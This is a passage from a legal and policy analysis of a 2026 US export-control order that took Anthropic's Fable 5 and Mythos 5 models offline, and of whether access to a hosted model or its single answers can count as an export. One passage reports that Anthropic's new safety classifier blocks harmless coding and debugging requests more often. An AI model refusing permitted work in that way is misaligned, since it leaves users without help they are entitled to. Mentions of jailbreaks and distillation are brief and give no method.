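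Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, gave some answers on July 14, when he testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), did not mention Anthropic. He was there to ask for more money, including to expand his enforcement staff from 299 positions to 669, because they had more cases and leads than they could handle. Committee members brought up the order themselves.

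According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He explained that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but that BIS can issue an is-informed letter without their formal sign-off. BIS could therefore restrict a model worldwide with less consultation than it would need to license one foreign customer to use it.

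Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's warning. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, and said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

This is hard to reconcile with some other statements on record. Lutnick had cited an evaluation by BIS when he withdrew the controls. The two offices may have split the work, with CAISI testing the models and BIS judging where they might end up. But Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If so, CAISI's view of the safeguards does not by itself explain why the government acted on June 12, although the researchers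 may have reached that view only afterwards.

Kessler also told the committee that other companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. Asked whether the administration would set public, industry-wide rules for evaluating advanced models, he answered, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

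Senators were still asking about legal authority in August. In a US Senate (2026) letter dated August 3, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats asked whether the administration would use export controls again to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States. They also asked how a company could contest such an order, including what notice it would get, whether it could submit technical evidence, and how it could appeal. They gave the administration 30 days to respond.

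### What the shutdown cost

People who defend computer systems were among the first to object. Stamos organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, and argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Over 40 security leaders had signed by the evening of June 14, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). By June 16, there were nearly 150 signatories, including people from Nvidia and Adobe.

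Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, while criminals and foreign governments kept the tools they were already using. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, argued that withdrawing the best model does not remove the threat, and said he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware that same week. The signatories also worried that if the government punishes a company because its model can find vulnerabilities, the next company may remove that ability from its own model, even though finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it.

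These are informed opinions, not measurements of harm. Nobody has counted the flaws that went unpatched in those weeks, and Fable had been public for only three days, so few organizations can have come to depend on it. The Glasswing partners probably lost more when Mythos went offline, because they had been chosen for their role in protecting widely used software. One problem outlasted the order. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

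Business customers had no warning. A company that had moved its work to Fable on Wednesday had to move it to another model on Friday night, and customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for access to return on those platforms as well. The senators feared that customers would avoid building American models into critical work and that some would choose Chinese ones. As evidence, they cited the share price of a blacklisted Chinese AI lab, which roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise gives some indication of what investors expected, but it does not show that any customers switched.

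The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic's foreign researchers needed a license to work with Mythos for two weeks, and with Fable for a few days longer, while the company was trying to satisfy the government about its safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, although Semafor reported that OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 only to a short list of government-approved partners.

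Allied countries reacted with alarm. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that the restrictions showed the danger of relying too much on American providers, the Associated Press reported on June 14. The European Commission said that such controls "should not be discriminatory." Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable before it went offline.

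European officials and other allies had expressed frustration at depending on decisions made in Washington, according to Semafor. The June 26 exemption did little to calm them, because every organization on the list was American. Even after Commerce withdrew the license requirement for everyone, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on when Glasswing's international partners could regain access to Mythos.

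## The legal dispute over whether access to a model is an export

On June 23, 2026, eleven days after Commerce sent its letter, an Anthropic customer called Legion LegalTech sued the government in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It dropped the case after Anthropic's models became available again, so no judge ruled on whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export. Commerce never conceded the point either.

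### What Legion lost and what it claimed

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company had a contract to use Fable 5 and said the model was "integral to building and operating its platform," according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It called the harm from the shutdown "immediate, irreparable, and existential," because competitors would gain a permanent advantage. The claim that the harm was existential is hard to believe, because Fable 5 had been public for three days and Anthropic's older models kept running.

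Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped Commerce from enforcing the order during the case. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions. It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts overturn unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions.

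Anthropic was not a party to the case. This could have been a problem for Legion, because a plaintiff has to show that the defendant caused its injury, and Anthropic had switched the models off. Legion answered, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed under threat of enforcement. That argument is convincing for the Canadian developers, whom the order covered directly, but less so for Legion's American staff, because Commerce had never required Anthropic to cut them off.

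Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never decided whether the withdrawal had made the case moot by leaving nothing for a judge to resolve.

The government could have argued that the case was moot, because Legion had wanted the order gone and its developers back at work, and now had both. But a defendant can't usually end a lawsuit by stopping the disputed conduct while remaining free to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back. In his June 30 letter, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace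 Treaty* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Legion therefore had a fair argument that its case was still alive, but as a small company with its model back, it had little reason to keep paying for a lawsuit.

### Is the model itself an item?

The EAR apply only to items, so Commerce had to identify one, and Lutnick named the two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) observed that if the models themselves were the controlled item, this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes "models", but the firm traced the word back to at least 1996, when BIS is very unlikely to have had products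 like Claude in mind.

Commerce has a good reply to this, which is that a working model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and someone could copy those files from a server onto a drive and carry it to Toronto. BIS had already classified weights as technology in 2025. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, as the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless wrote in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* when setting out the government's side. Legion argued that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, but this helps its case little because Section 744.22, one of the two provisions Lutnick invoked, applies to any item subject to the EAR, even one that is not on the control list.

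Commerce would have more trouble explaining what kind of item a model is. If a model is technology, it must be information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Mayer Brown pointed out that Lutnick did not name one. Hacking tools are the obvious candidate, since the control list covers some software and equipment for breaking into computers.

Commerce could avoid the question of whether the model is necessary for something else by calling it software. But inside the United States, the deemed-export rule covers source code and not object code. Weights are lists of numbers that a machine processes and nobody reads, so they look more like object code. If a court agreed, a Canadian researcher at Anthropic's San Francisco office could handle them without a license. Commerce would do better to call the model technology and specify what it is for.

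### Does using a model release it?

Even if a model is an item, Legion's developers never received it, because the weights stayed on the provider's servers. "There's no 'export' here to restrict," wrote Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (2026). He also thought Lutnick's letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all," according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

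If he is right, Anthropic could have left Fable running, because Lutnick had required a license to export the models or release them to foreign persons, and Anthropic was doing neither when it served customers. But that decision would have taken courage, since criminal penalties had been threatened and officials plainly expected the model to go offline.

Commerce has to prove an ordinary export when the user is abroad, as Legion's developers in Canada are, and a deemed export when the user is a foreign person in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in Boston.

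A Harvard Law Review essay on deemed exports relies on BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology is not a release. It concludes that treating a prompt and its answer as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch." For users abroad, the best authority is BIS's cloud advisory opinions, which were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein also point to a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power that BIS already had. This evidence is modest, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and a court might not read much into one that had passed only the House.

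Commerce would have some arguments for treating access to a model as an export. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, thought there were "probably ways you could do it," although he had not yet seen the letter when he spoke to Schneider (2026) for *Emergency Pod*. One argument is based on the deemed-export rule, which covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology. Commerce could argue that a provider transfers a model's usefulness to a customer even if it reveals nothing about how the model works. But the rule requires a transfer of technology or source code, and the ability to use something is neither, just as a foreign visitor who drives a rented car does not receive the technology for making it.

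#### The distillation argument and the object-code reply

Distillation gives Commerce a better argument. A rival laboratory sends a hosted model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Its model gains some of the same abilities without the laboratory ever seeing the original weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models this way. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a disputed, single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group might do this to Mythos. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can carry a model's abilities abroad, access amounts to a slow transfer of the model.

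Harvard Law Review compares distilling a model from its answers to recovering source code from object code, the compiled form of a program. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code, though the process is difficult and inefficient. The deemed-export rule still lets a company in Boston give a Canadian employee the object code without a license. If sharing object code doesn't count as releasing the source code, even though someone could reconstruct it, it is hard to see why providing an answer should count as releasing the model just because distillation is possible.

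Commerce could reply that BIS excluded object code by writing an explicit exception, and has never written one for AI models. It could add that distillation may be far more practical than reverse engineering, as Anthropic's complaints suggest. The exception also applies only inside the United States. Emailing the compiled program to Toronto is an ordinary export, so the comparison helps the engineer in Boston more than Legion's developers in Canada. Those developers have the simpler answer that the emailed program counts as an export because the program itself goes to Toronto, while Fable never left the server.

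The bigger problem for Commerce is that its order covers much more than distillation. Distilling a model takes a very large number of queries and an intent to train on the answers. A few developers writing software for lawyers were not doing that. The distillation argument might justify treating a large distillation campaign as a transfer, or restricting accounts that appear to be running one. But to restrict a Canadian's first prompt, Commerce has to rely on what she might do after many thousands more, and BIS had already said that potential access is not enough.

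Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that particular answers are themselves controlled technology. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention answers.

Commerce could also ask a court to defer to its reading of its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed such deference only where a regulation is genuinely ambiguous, and said courts should rarely defer to a new reading that conflicts with an old one. BIS had told companies since 2009 that they could sell computing power to foreigners without exporting anything, so its new position would probably get little deference.

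### A military-intelligence rule for the whole world

Lutnick's first legal ground, section 744.22, covers intelligence and reconnaissance organizations within foreign armed forces. It allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" of an item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach one of these organizations in a listed country. The list includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but not Canada. Lutnick nevertheless used the section to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

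Phillips-Robins objected that the EAR and similar laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products." Mayer Brown thought public reports of the models' offensive abilities supported a finding of risk to some degree, but it knew of no precedent for using that risk to require a license worldwide, regardless of the user's country or purpose.

Commerce's best reply is that the rule also covers diversion, which usually runs through other countries. A Chinese military-intelligence officer might use a front company in Singapore or someone else's account, and Anthropic had no reliable way to detect him, so a restriction limited to the listed countries would have been easy to evade. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access in roughly this way, as a precaution needed because safeguards did not work. Commerce's case would then depend on the disputed evidence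 about the jailbreak.

But almost anything useful to an army can be diverted. If the risk of diversion justifies a worldwide requirement, BIS could impose one on laptops, and the list of countries would no longer limit anything. The word "specific" also suggests a narrower requirement, like those in the usual letters about particular Chinese customers, which Just Security describes. Lutnick's June 26 exemption shows that narrower terms were possible, because it let foreign employees of listed institutions use Mythos regardless of nationality. Commerce could fairly answer that it needed those two weeks to decide whom to trust.

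A court could uphold the order for users in the listed countries, or for particular people who might be acting for them, and strike down the rest. A partial ruling like this would have been enough for Legion, whose developers were in Canada.

### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick's second ground, ECRA's power over emerging technologies in section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, has no list of countries. But it covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)." Under that subsection, the president sets up a process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies jointly identify these technologies. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would slow its spread, and how controls would affect research in the United States. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

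The US House of Representatives letter of June 18 includes a question about whether Commerce had followed this process. It cites section 4817(b)(2), but the notice-and-comment requirement is in subsection (a). Under section 4817(b)(2), Commerce decides how strict a control should be in coordination with Defense, State and other agencies, and must consider end uses, end users and the countries that existing controls restrict. Kessler told Congress that the order had received no interagency review, which would be a problem for Commerce under either subsection.

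According to S&P Global, he believes is-informed letters do not need one. That is a reasonable description of how BIS uses them under the EAR, but it does not resolve the question about section 4817, where Congress made the joint identification of a technology a condition for controlling it.

Commerce's best answer is the text of the statute, in which Congress gave "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control. An is-informed letter does this. Interim controls would be of little use if officials had to finish a long public process first, because a dangerous technology might spread in the meantime. Commerce could also say that it had already consulted the public, since BIS asked for comments in November 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence and machine learning.

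The 2018 consultation is weak support, however. BIS was asking which technologies within some very broad categories it should control, and it did not settle on AI models with advanced hacking skills. The word "interim" describes the control, not the agencies' identification of the technology. The more natural reading is that once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce can restrict it by letter while it writes a permanent rule. Commerce's reading would let it pick any new product, declare it an emerging technology and restrict it the same day. Congress did not say that Commerce could do this, though it might have wanted to allow it in an emergency.

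The House members also asked about section 4813(a)(15), which lets Commerce set up processes for informing individual companies that they need a license. This gives Commerce general authority to send such letters without a public process. But it does not establish a reason for requiring a license, so Commerce would still have to rely on section 744.22 and its list of countries. All of these provisions apply only if there is an export, reexport or transfer to license.

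### Was Fable already public?

The Harvard Law Review calls the EAR's exclusion for published software and technology (section 734.7) "a plausible out" for Anthropic, since anyone could subscribe to Fable. The argument would not work for Mythos, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners.

The argument that a company "publishes" a model by letting the public use it has problems even for Fable. Customers could use Fable but could not copy it or take it apart, and letting people use a program on a server does not ordinarily count as publishing it. If Fable's weights were "published", Anthropic could send them to Beijing without a license, and no court is likely to accept that.

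The argument works better as a response to Commerce. If using Fable does not reveal the model, there was no release and no deemed export. If using it does reveal the model, Anthropic had been revealing it to the public since June 9, which looks a lot like publication. Commerce could reply that access releases some of the model's technology but that customers are not free to pass it on, and the publication exclusion requires that further dissemination be unrestricted. Commerce would then have to explain exactly what customers had received.

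### Informational materials

Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials," a term from sanctions law. IEEPA lets the president block many dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. In 1988, Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in books, films and other informational materials, even indirectly. The amendment was meant to let Americans exchange ideas with people in sanctioned countries.

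In 2020, a judge in the court where Legion later sued relied partly on this protection to block the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok downloads, because the ban would indirectly have restricted the videos and other material that users shared. A lawyer could make the same argument against a ban on using a model, because much of what the model produces is text that no one would think of controlling.

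Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the sanctions, applies the protection only to materials that are complete when the transaction takes place. A book on a warehouse shelf qualifies, but a model writes its answer after the customer asks. A more serious difficulty is that the Berman Amendment limits IEEPA, whereas Lutnick had relied on ECRA, which contains no such protection. Legion would have had to show that IEEPA applied to the order.

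The argument still matters because it could stop the government from simply switching statutes. IEEPA covers more than exports, and Harvard Law Review notes that OFAC's Russia sanctions already prohibit providing certain "cloud-based services." The government could therefore try to restrict access to a model through sanctions, without claiming that anything had been exported. But it would then face the Berman Amendment and would also need a suitable emergency. The existing emergency for information technology probably would not qualify, according to the essay, because the president declared it mainly to deal with risky imports. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

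The Russia sanctions weaken Commerce's case in another way. To stop Americans from providing cloud services to Russia, the government used a law that covers services and named cloud services expressly. Lutnick did not use such a law or expressly name cloud services.

### Could a court have stopped the order?

Legion had good arguments on several of these points, but it could still have lost. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts most of what Commerce does under ECRA from the APA, including the APA's provisions for challenging agency decisions in court, so Legion's APA claim would probably have failed at the outset. Without that claim, Legion could not easily have argued that the evidence for the jailbreak was thin, or that Commerce had treated Anthropic differently from OpenAI for no good reason.

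A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. FedEx did both when it sued Commerce in 2019. It complained that the EAR could make it liable for controlled goods hidden in any of the millions of packages it carries each day. The district court in Washington dismissed the case in 2020, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

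An *ultra vires* claim is hard to win because the challenger must show more than a misreading of the law. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described the test as whether an agency has acted entirely in excess of its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. A judge could think that Commerce misread "release" and still conclude that the mistake was not extreme enough. Arguments based only on BIS's regulations or its old advisory opinions are particularly vulnerable, since neither is a statute.

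Legion's best response would have been that ECRA defines an export as either sending an item out of the country or releasing or transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside it, and that Commerce can't add a third kind by letter. Skipping the interagency process also violated the statute, if Commerce had to follow it. But Commerce has a textual answer on that point, and under this test even a fairly weak one might be enough.

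Judges also tend to be cautious when the government cites national security. But courts disagreed sharply over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a dispute that involved different laws. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat and called the designation "unlawful retaliation." Legion's case would have gone to the Washington court on appeal.

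Anthropic might have had a retaliation claim that its customer did not. The Constitution prohibits the government from punishing a company for its speech, and the limits on APA review do not clearly prevent a court from hearing such a claim. Rozenshtein noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out. A lawyer could use that as evidence of retaliation, though it would not prove why Lutnick, who runs a different department, signed the letter. Anthropic negotiated instead of bringing the claim.

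A provider that receives such a letter has one other way to test the law, which is to keep the service running, wait for the government to bring a case, and argue in its defense that it never exported anything. Prosecutors would have to prove every element of the offense, including the export. But if the judge rejected that argument, the company and its executives could face ECRA's civil and criminal penalties.

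## The proposal to treat single answers as controlled technology

Commerce would struggle to prove that someone who uses a hosted AI model has received the model, but it could more easily prove that she has received an answer. Three days after the order to Anthropic, Rozenshtein wrote that the EAR might cover certain answers directly. For instance, an answer containing information necessary to develop or use a listed hacking tool is arguably technology, and the user plainly receives it.

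Treating single answers as controlled technology is the strongest legal route to a query-level control. It needs no new statute, and BIS left room for it in 2014 by writing that a cloud service might export technology without exporting software. It also treats AI companies like everyone else. A consultant in Boston who emails an unpublished method for casting turbine blades to a client in Shanghai needs a license. It would be odd if the consultant could avoid that requirement by having a chatbot send the method instead.

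A rule about answers could also be far more precise than the June order, which cut off foreign users from Fable's help with novels and spreadsheets as well as with finding software flaws. The control list covers particular technologies, many of them agreed on with other countries, so most answers would remain unrestricted for everyone. Americans in the United States would not need a license for any answer. Cremean argued that any future AI controls should be narrowly written, and a rule about answers would be about as narrow as a control on AI can be.

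Hoefer observed that the EAR were designed for discrete transfers, such as releasing a file or transmitting a dataset, and do not easily fit a model that responds in real time. Treating single answers as controlled technology avoids some of this difficulty, because a written answer is a discrete item that one party sends to another.

### Why it can't support a ban in advance

The Harvard Law Review raises two objections to the theory. One is that Lutnick's letter did not mention individual answers or identify the controlled items Anthropic's models might help someone make. This is a good objection to the letter, but BIS could meet it by writing a new letter that lists the relevant ECCNs.

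The essay's other, more serious objection is that when Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, the answers it might have worried about did not exist yet. At most, the users had potential access to them, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Commerce therefore can't easily bar a Canadian engineer from a model on the ground that a future answer might contain turbine know-how.

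The theory therefore applies only after the model has produced an answer. Someone then has to decide, before the user reads the answer, whether it is controlled.

### The test for each answer

To apply the EAR to an answer, a provider would have to work through roughly these questions:

1. Is the answer information necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and does BIS or another agency control it?
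2. Has someone already published it, or does another exclusion apply?
3. Which ECCN covers it, and is it "required" in the sense that the entry uses?
4. Who is reading it, and which country counts as the destination?
5. Does a license exception apply, and do any end-use or end-user rules override it?

The first question already requires technical judgment. AI models make mistakes, and an incorrect manufacturing method is not necessary for making anything, so a provider would have to know whether an answer is right before it could know whether it is technology. It would be easier to block everything that looks like a controlled method, but the provider would then also block answers that the law does not restrict.

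Most answers fall outside the EAR because the information in them is already published. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also excludes information that appears in patents or is taught in university catalog courses, non-proprietary descriptions of systems, and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Since models learn largely from public text, much of what they write about technology should fall under one of these exclusions.

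But a model can also combine public facts into a method that nobody has published. The exclusion covers information that someone has made available to the public, so a method doesn't qualify just because a clever reader could have worked it out. BIS also treats a modified design as a new item, so know-how for an improved detector can be technology for a new product even if textbooks describe the old one. A provider can confirm that information is public by finding a copy, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it isn't public.

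For many entries the provider must then apply the narrow test of "required" technology. In BIS's 400 MHz example, someone has to know that methods D and E take the product over the threshold. Other entries have no such threshold. BIS gives the example of military aircraft, where any technology peculiar to making the aircraft for military use is "required," "regardless of significance." A trivial detail can therefore need a license under one entry while an indispensable method under another does not.

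Even reading the list takes some care. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* explains that double quotation marks indicate a term defined in the regulations, but that terms without them may also be defined.

For the last two questions, the provider needs to know the reader's citizenship or residency, which is difficult for separate reasons, and whether she is on a list of restricted parties. Some exceptions also have conditions that are easier to meet in a contract than in a conversation. The exception known as TSR, for instance, requires an exporter to get a written assurance from the recipient before exporting.

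### Two answers about infrared detectors

Infrared detectors sense heat, and people use them in firefighting cameras, satellites and weapons. BIS (2016) expanded its controls on some software and technology for civilian detectors that also have military uses. Suppose an engineer in Boston asks a model how these detectors work, and the model gives an explanation found in any physics textbook. She then asks how to manufacture a particular high-performance detector, and the model gives an accurate, unpublished process.

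| Question | Textbook explanation | Unpublished manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|
| Is it technology? | Possibly, but the provider need not decide | Yes |
| Is it already published? | Yes, so the EAR do not apply | No |
| Which ECCN? | None | Probably 6E002, which covers production technology for listed sensors |
| Is it "required"? | Irrelevant | Only the steps responsible for the controlled performance |
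| License for a Canadian reader? | No | Normally no |
| License for a Chinese reader? | No | Yes, unless an exception applies |

The textbook explanation is easy to classify because once the provider establishes that the information is published, it need not ask who the reader is. Classifying the manufacturing process requires an expert and may involve two agencies. If the detector belongs to a military imaging system, the State Department may control the information, and the provider would have to restart the analysis under different rules.

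A detector manufacturer also has to classify this kind of information, but its engineers know which product the process belongs to, what performance the product achieves and whether the company has ever disclosed the process. They classify it once and apply the result to every copy. An AI provider has only a few paragraphs of text with no product attached, and the model may word them differently the next time someone asks.

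Many answers fall between these examples. An answer might be mostly textbook physics, plus one temperature setting that the model learned from a conference talk or inferred. The setting counts as published if the conference was open to the interested public, but it may be the controlled part of the answer if the model inferred it.

### Hacking know-how and the reader's purpose

Cyberattacks prompted the June order, so the entries on "intrusion software" are a natural place to try the theory. Roughly speaking, intrusion software gets past a computer's defenses in order to take data or change how the machine runs. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) lists the main entries:

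- 4A005 covers systems and equipment specially designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software.
- 4D004 covers software that does the same.
- 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software, as well as technology for the listed tools.

The list does not cover intrusion software itself. BIS classifies an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, as EAR99 even if its author has kept it private, though a military exploit may fall under the State Department's rules. A working exploit written by a model may therefore need no license for most readers, even though an unpublished explanation of how to develop exploits might need one.

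4E001 also excludes technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. BIS added this exclusion after its first proposed version of the controls, in 2015, received almost 300 comments, many of them worried about legitimate security research, according to BIS (2022). The United States then negotiated narrower wording with its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls.

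The exclusion makes sense for security researchers, but it is hard to apply to an answer because it depends on purpose. The same explanation of a flaw can be EAR99 if a researcher is helping a software company fix it and controlled under 4E001 if she is planning a break-in, so the text alone can't settle its classification. In June, Katie Moussouris said that Amazon's findings concerned defensive work. If she was right, 4E001 may not have covered much of what alarmed the government.

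According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls to Combat Malicious Cyber*, when the entries do apply, an exporter needs a license for every destination except Canada unless an exception is available. The main exception, ACE, allows many exports to private customers in friendly countries, and to banks, insurers and hospitals in most others. It generally does not cover government users in countries of concern, or exports where the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission. The provider might therefore have to learn the reader's nationality, employer and intentions before giving a single answer about a software flaw.

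### How many licenses would this take?

Suppose that AI providers give a billion answers a day and that one in a million needs a license. That would mean 1,000 license applications a day, or 365,000 a year. These figures are hypothetical, and the true share of answers that contain controlled technology is unknown.

That is about twelve times the roughly 30,500 applications that BIS processed in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. If only one answer in ten million needed a license, BIS would still get 36,500 extra applications a year, more than doubling its workload.

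BIS has few people to spare for this. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the part of BIS that reviews applications had 218 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, one more than in 2013. Over roughly the same period, annual applications rose by 53 percent, to almost 38,000 in 2023. BIS has since lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*. If each position handled as many applications as in 2025, BIS would need roughly 2,600 positions for the AI answers alone. This estimate is crude because some of the 218 positions involve writing rules or other work.

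The Departments of Defense, Energy and State would also need more staff. They have 30 days to make a recommendation once BIS refers an application to them, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. GAO found that officials at these agencies could not easily get all the relevant information, partly because BIS keeps it in several classified and unclassified systems. Energy officials sometimes did not know that a background report on a foreign buyer existed.

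BIS defends its speed by noting that its 2025 average of 62 days was well within the 90-day legal benchmark and close to the 60 days of 2024, despite a long government shutdown. But some applications take much longer. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), 66 percent of companies had licenses pending for three months or more, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. These companies trade with China, so their cases are probably harder than most. Licenses for chip exports even to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

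Even if BIS hired enough people to keep its average at 62 days, about 62,000 AI answers would be waiting for a decision at any time. Few users would wait two months for a chatbot's reply. A provider would be much more likely to withhold the answer than to apply for a license, so BIS would probably never see most of the 365,000 applications. The license requirement would then work as a ban, and the provider would decide what it covers.

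A provider could also apply for broader licenses. Exporters often get one license for a series of transfers, so an AI company might ask for permission to give a certain aerospace firm's Indian engineers answers about certain technologies. This could greatly reduce the number of applications, and it is probably the only way licensing could work at this scale. But BIS would then be approving customers, and much of the control would apply to accounts instead of single queries.

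### Who is liable for an answer nobody expected?

An exporter normally knows what it is sending. At an AI company, probably nobody has read the answer before the user does, and perhaps nobody there ever will.

This does not protect the provider from civil fines, because BIS does not have to prove that a violator knew what it was exporting. FedEx objected to a similar rule in the lawsuit it lost in 2022. An AI provider is in a weaker position than FedEx in one respect, because its own model writes the answers, whereas FedEx ships boxes that its customers have packed.

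The potential fines are also out of proportion to the transactions. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum civil fine for a small transaction to $374,474 per violation, while an answer may be worth only a few cents. A provider that gave a thousand unlicensed answers a day would be exposed to about $374 million in fines for each day's answers. By comparison, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million in 2026 over shipments of chipmaking equipment to a restricted company, which BIS called its second-largest stand-alone penalty. A provider can't plan on leniency, even though BIS would surely not seek the maximum for every answer and completed only 53 administrative enforcement cases in fiscal year 2025.

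Criminal liability requires willfulness, so an answer that no one expected would rarely lead to a prosecution. But if a provider's tests show that its model sometimes describes a controlled manufacturing process, and the provider releases the model anyway, prosecutors could argue that it knew unlicensed exports were highly likely. Deliberately not testing is also risky, because BIS infers knowledge from willful avoidance of facts. The safest course is to test and act on the results, although the most careful companies will then have the most detailed records of what their models can reveal.

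The user may also be liable. Under section 734.15, causing a release of technology "to yourself or another person" requires the same authorization as exporting it. The section covers releases caused by using passwords and similar access information or "otherwise." A foreign engineer who tricks a model into describing a controlled process arguably causes a release to herself. On a literal reading, she also does so if she asks an innocent question and unexpectedly receives that description, though penalizing her would be harsh.

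BIS could reduce the provider's risk by specifying which precautions are enough, as it has for certain encryption software on the internet. A company that offers this software for download must check whether requests from most foreign countries come from government addresses, tell recipients that export controls apply, and get an acknowledgment. If the company's precautions are adequate, making the software available does not by itself count as exporting it.

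These checks are easy to automate because the company already knows what is in the file. For AI answers, BIS would have to let providers rely on a classifier. It would also have to set an acceptable error rate and update that standard as models improved. Hoefer doubts that agencies have the technical capacity to judge what the most advanced models add to what is already available.

### The speech objection

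Much of what an AI model writes is text that people would ordinarily be free to share, so a licensing rule for answers would raise First Amendment questions. The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to post encryption programs online.

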